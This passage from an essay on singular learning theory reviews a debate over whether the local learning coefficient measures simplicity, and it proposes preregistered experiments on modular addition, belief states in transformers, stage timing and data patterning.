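The only training point in the original version was (0, 0), which both the zero function and x⁴ fit. Skalse claimed that x⁴ has the lower LLC, because its five factors can vary in many ways while their product stays at 1. Murfet replied that many settings also give the zero function, and Skalse changed the training point to (1, 1).

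The example doesn't work in either version. With a single training point, every exact fit has an LLC of ½, because θ₁ alone can correct any error. With enough points to determine the polynomial, each of the five coefficients contributes ½ whatever its correct value, so the LLC is always 5/2. Levine works through the case of two factors whose product should be zero and also gets ½, with an extra logarithm in the volume.

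Murfet pointed out that the argument does not need this particular example. It needs only some model in which the zero function has a higher LLC than x². One parameter is enough:

f(x) = (1 − a²)x².

Setting a = 1 gives the zero function, and the loss near that point grows like (a − 1)², so the LLC is ½. Setting a = 0 gives x², and the loss there grows like a⁴, so the LLC is ¼. By this measure x² is the simpler function, although almost anyone would call the zero function simpler.

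Murfet answered that the LLC measures a different kind of complexity from the one Skalse had in mind, which was something like Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function. The LLC measures how much extra precision a particular model needs to improve a nearly correct setting of its parameters. Watanabe also proved that a Bayesian learner's average error on new data is about λ/n when the model contains the true function. With 1,000 examples, the one-parameter model would have an average error of about 0.0005 nats if the true function were zero and 0.00025 if it were x². The theorem holds here, but it doesn't give the model a bias toward the zero function.

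Murfet then separated two questions. He thought singular learning theory came close to explaining how models with more parameters than they seem to need can do well on new data at all. He said it was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do well on the data people care about, because that would require some fact about neural networks that does not hold for singular models in general. Skalse agreed that this was exactly the criticism. Murfet also conceded that some popular accounts had led readers to think the theory had answered the second question, and said he saw its value in understanding phase transitions and emerging structure.

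Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that the learning coefficient does depend on the map from parameters to functions. He is right, and this dependence is why the coefficient differs between x² and zero in the one-parameter model. But until someone calculates the coefficient for a given model, the theory does not identify which functions that model should prefer.

Another commenter suggested why the two kinds of complexity might agree in neural networks. If a network with three neurons generated the data and the learner has four, the spare neuron can vary freely, which lowers the LLC. Skalse expects low LLCs and simple functions to go together in neural networks, but treats this as an additional assumption that researchers have to justify.

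### What singular learning theory rules out

Skalse's objection implies that what a network learns can contradict the theory only if somebody has independently found the LLCs of the competing solutions. Otherwise, if a network learns x² where a researcher expected zero, the researcher can always suppose that x² had the lower LLC.

According to singular learning theory, if two solutions have equal loss, the posterior cannot keep favouring the one with the higher local learning coefficient (LLC) as the amount of data grows. If SGD follows the posterior, it should not keep converging to that solution either. The LLCs determine which solution the theory rules out, so a fair test has to measure them in separate networks before anyone sees which solution the new networks learn.

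Mathematicians could make the theory easier to refute by working out which solutions have the lowest LLC. Levine poses this as an open problem for quadratic networks that add numbers modulo p. These networks can solve the task exactly with neurons that each carry a wave of a single frequency. The problem is to prove or refute that, within a suitable bounded region, every exact solution with the lowest LLC has this form. The smallest interesting case has p = 5 and nine hidden neurons. If the claim were proved, the theory would favour a particular mechanism over others that fit equally well, and researchers could check for it in the weights. Researchers already know that trained networks often use such waves, so a test on a related task whose solutions nobody has examined would be more informative.

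### What could count against belief states

Computational mechanics has a similar problem. If belief states may appear in any layer or combination of layers, a five-layer network has 31 places to look. Suppose a false theory has a 5% chance of seeming to match in each place, independently of the others. It then has about an 80% chance of matching in at least one. Even if a true theory would produce a match 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. If the researcher commits to one combination before looking, and a true theory would match there 80% of the time, the ratio is 16.

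The choice of layer is only part of the difficulty, because "the network represents belief states" can mean several things.

| Claim | Observation that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| The layers contain the information somewhere | Contexts with different belief states produce identical activations in every layer |
| The belief states can be read linearly from the joined layers | A map fitted on some belief states fails to place the others |
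| Training produces this arrangement | Untrained networks show it equally well |
| The network uses the belief states to predict | Replacing one belief state with another leaves later predictions unchanged |

The claim that the information exists somewhere in a transformer is nearly impossible to refute, because it holds even before training. The other claims could fail, but a failure would be evidence only against a hypothesis about what training produces. Researchers have to state that hypothesis beforehand. Otherwise, they can respond to a failure by claiming only that the information exists somewhere.

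Testing the last claim requires an intervention. Levine warns that a linear map may pick up something merely correlated with what the network uses. Researchers can check this by overwriting part of an activation with its value from another input and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes.

Four experiments could put both theories at risk. The thresholds in them are illustrative.

### Modular addition under two theories

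Addition modulo p is a suitable task for a comparison with mean-field theory, although both theories fit the local learning coefficient (LLC) growing with network width. How the LLC grows with p mainly shows what kind of solution a network has found. In *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) found that the LLC grew roughly linearly with p in networks that generalised, but roughly with the square of p in networks that memorised. Going from p = 31 to p = 53 should therefore multiply the LLC by about 1.7 in networks that generalise and 2.9 in networks that memorise.

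The amount per neuron is a better test. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* gives (3p − 1)/2 for each active neuron, which is 46, 64 and 79 for p = 31, 43 and 53. Mean-field theory gives a numerical integral, and no known publication states its value for these networks. Someone would have to calculate that value and count the active neurons from the weights before running the sampler. The two predictions would also need to differ by well over 12%, because Lakkapragada's estimates missed an exact coefficient by that much. Either theory would fail if the measured amount per neuron differed from its prediction by more than 15% in most networks.

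For p = 53, widening the network from 128 to 512 neurons raises the formula's LLC from 10,112 to 40,448, so by the λ/n law, the average error on new data should also quadruple.

Mean-field theory suggests instead that the error should not keep growing with width. In *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), Vaintrob and Kaarel Hänni proved that if a network of moderate width can learn a task from a moderate number of examples, so can an infinitely wide one, provided the regularisation is strong enough. ("Moderate" means at most polynomial in the number of inputs.) Vaintrob explains the theorem in *generalization and infinite width*. The prediction about error is an inference, because the theorem assumes bounded activation functions, which quadratic ones are not, and allows the number of examples to change by a polynomial factor.

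Researchers could draw 100,000 examples, repeating the 2,809 possible sums with fresh noise in each answer. That is slightly more than one example per weight in the wider network, which has 81,408 weights. They would then sample weights around the generalising solution at both widths, with the regularisation that mean-field theory requires. If the error less than doubled, singular learning theory would fail to describe networks with this much data, and if it more than tripled, the mean-field inference would fail. Neither result would contradict Watanabe's theorem, which holds only when the number of examples is large enough.

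The researchers should also register which version of mean-field theory they are testing. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) reports that a simple version captured the start of feature learning as a phase transition but failed to predict the full learning curve. An extended version with an added mechanism predicted the error on new data across dataset sizes and noise levels.

### Belief states for machines that outsiders choose

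In this test, researchers register their program for calculating belief states and a fixed rule for joining the layers, and an outsider chooses ten machines. Each machine must have belief states that give the same next-token probabilities but different predictions for later tokens. The Zero-One-Random process would qualify, but Mess3 would not.

The main rival explanation is that the network tracks only next-token probabilities. To rule this out, the researchers group contexts by their correct next-token probabilities and subtract the group's average belief state from each context's belief state. No function of those probabilities can predict the remainder. They then measure how much of the remainder a linear map can recover from the activations, in contexts whose belief states were not used to fit the map. They use untrained copies of the networks as a second baseline.

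The linear storage hypothesis would fail if the networks came within 5% of the lowest possible loss on at least eight machines, but on most of those machines the trained activations recovered no more of the remainder than the untrained ones. The test requires low loss because a network that has not learned the task provides no evidence about how successful networks store beliefs.

Balcells and colleagues have already compared language models with next-token probabilities, but they selected the machines themselves. An outsider may choose more varied machines, which would make a success stronger evidence. If each machine had an 80% chance of passing when the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance when it is false, and the results were independent, eight passes out of ten would give a likelihood ratio of about 830,000. If the machines were so alike that they all passed or failed together, ten passes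 would give a ratio of only 8, the same as one pass.

### Stages on an unseen mixture of data

Researchers could try to derive the timing of a transformer's stages from singular learning theory. They would train networks on several mixtures of code and ordinary text, save the solutions before and after each stage, and then measure the loss and LLC of these solutions on a mixture that no network has trained on. Ignoring the constants, the free energy formula puts the switch where

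n / log n = (difference in LLC) / (difference in loss).

Suppose, as a made-up example, that forming induction heads lowers the loss by 0.02 and raises the LLC by 30. The switch then comes at about 14,400 examples. If the new mixture has less repetition and induction heads lower the loss by only 0.01, the switch comes at about 31,000 examples, or 2.2 times as many. The formula counts examples, not training steps, so the researchers would use the old mixtures to set one conversion factor and then keep it fixed.

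Another group would make a rival forecast using only loss curves. It would note when the loss dropped on the old mixtures, fit a smooth trend to those times, and use the trend to predict the times for the new mixture. Both groups would register their predictions of the order of three named changes in behaviour and the step at which each reaches half its final strength. The theory's forecast would fail if it got the order wrong in most of ten new networks, or if its average error in log steps was no smaller than that of the rival forecast. The researchers should also say beforehand how they will treat a stage in which the loss and the LLC both fall.

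*Developmental stages in multi problem grokking*, a course project, is a small precedent for changing the mixture. It trained a toy transformer on modular addition and multiplication, and tracked the LLC while varying the proportion of the two. The project shows how the curves respond to a mixture, but this test requires a forecast for a mixture before training begins.

### A calculated change to the data

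Wang and Murfet have so far used patterning to change induction heads and which of two bracket rules a model learns. A harder test would target a structure that nobody has studied with susceptibilities. For example, an outsider might choose the model's ability to match a verb to a distant subject as the target, and name three other abilities that patterning should leave unchanged.

The researchers would calculate a small change to the data and predict how much it should improve accuracy on new sentences. They should measure accuracy directly, because using susceptibilities to judge the result could repeat an error in the calculation. They would apply 1%, 2% and 4% of the change, and also reverse it. For changes this small, the effect on accuracy should be roughly proportional to the size of the change, and the reversed change should reduce accuracy.

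Two rival methods would be allowed to change the data by the same amount, one choosing examples by the dot product of gradients and the other following a linguist's guess. The calculation would fail if accuracy moved in the wrong direction, if the improvement was less than half or more than twice the predicted size, or if the three other abilities changed as much as the target. If the effect matched the calculation but the gradient method did equally well, patterning would have worked, but the result would give no reason to prefer the theory behind it.

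The researchers should first sample weights near an existing network under the new data, since the equation concerns those weights, and then train 20 new networks from scratch. If the sampled weights respond as calculated but the new networks do not, the fault probably lies in going from the local posterior to SGD, not in the sampler.

### Which explanations deserve the effort

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that researchers spend too much effort on puzzles that rarely arise in practice, such as grokking, which appears mostly on small algorithmic datasets. They distinguish narrow hypotheses, designed to fit a single phenomenon, from broad theories about how networks learn, and recommend using the puzzles to test the broad theories.

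Jeffares and van der Schaar showed how easily a narrow hypothesis can fit known results by rounding the weights of networks and counting the prime numbers among them. The count tracked performance on new data in an example of grokking and in double descent, where adding parameters first worsens performance and then improves it. The calculation never used the test labels. Nobody thinks that prime numbers cause grokking, and they conclude that an explanation needs predictive power beyond the data that suggested it.

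Cullen and colleagues emphasise that their LLC estimates closely follow the loss on new data despite using only training data. The count of primes in the joke also followed that loss closely, which casts doubt on some of the evidence about the LLC. The LLC still has a much stronger case, because Watanabe defined it for independent reasons and its formula also gives values for networks of other sizes. Cullen and colleagues also found that the LLC and the total curvature of the loss rose and fell together during grokking but separated afterwards, when the LLC kept falling and the curvature rose. They explained this separation after seeing it. A more useful test would be to predict when it should happen in a different network.

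Jeffares and van der Schaar consider the objection that nobody can know in advance which theories will prove useful. They reply that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one, and that funders and researchers make such estimates all the time. They also address people who study networks out of curiosity. They reply that most people in the field want their work to be useful eventually, and ask only that researchers give usefulness more thought.

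Their standard covers usefulness as well as truth, and a result can have one without the other. A forecast of stages from loss curves might help a developer choose a data mixture even if it explained nothing. A result about neurons that add numbers modulo 53 has no direct use, but it could show whether Watanabe's formula applies when a network has about as many examples as weights. By their argument, the modular addition test is worth running for that reason, and not as another explanation of grokking. It also takes little computation. The patterning test is closer to practical use but takes far more computation, because it requires calculating susceptibilities.
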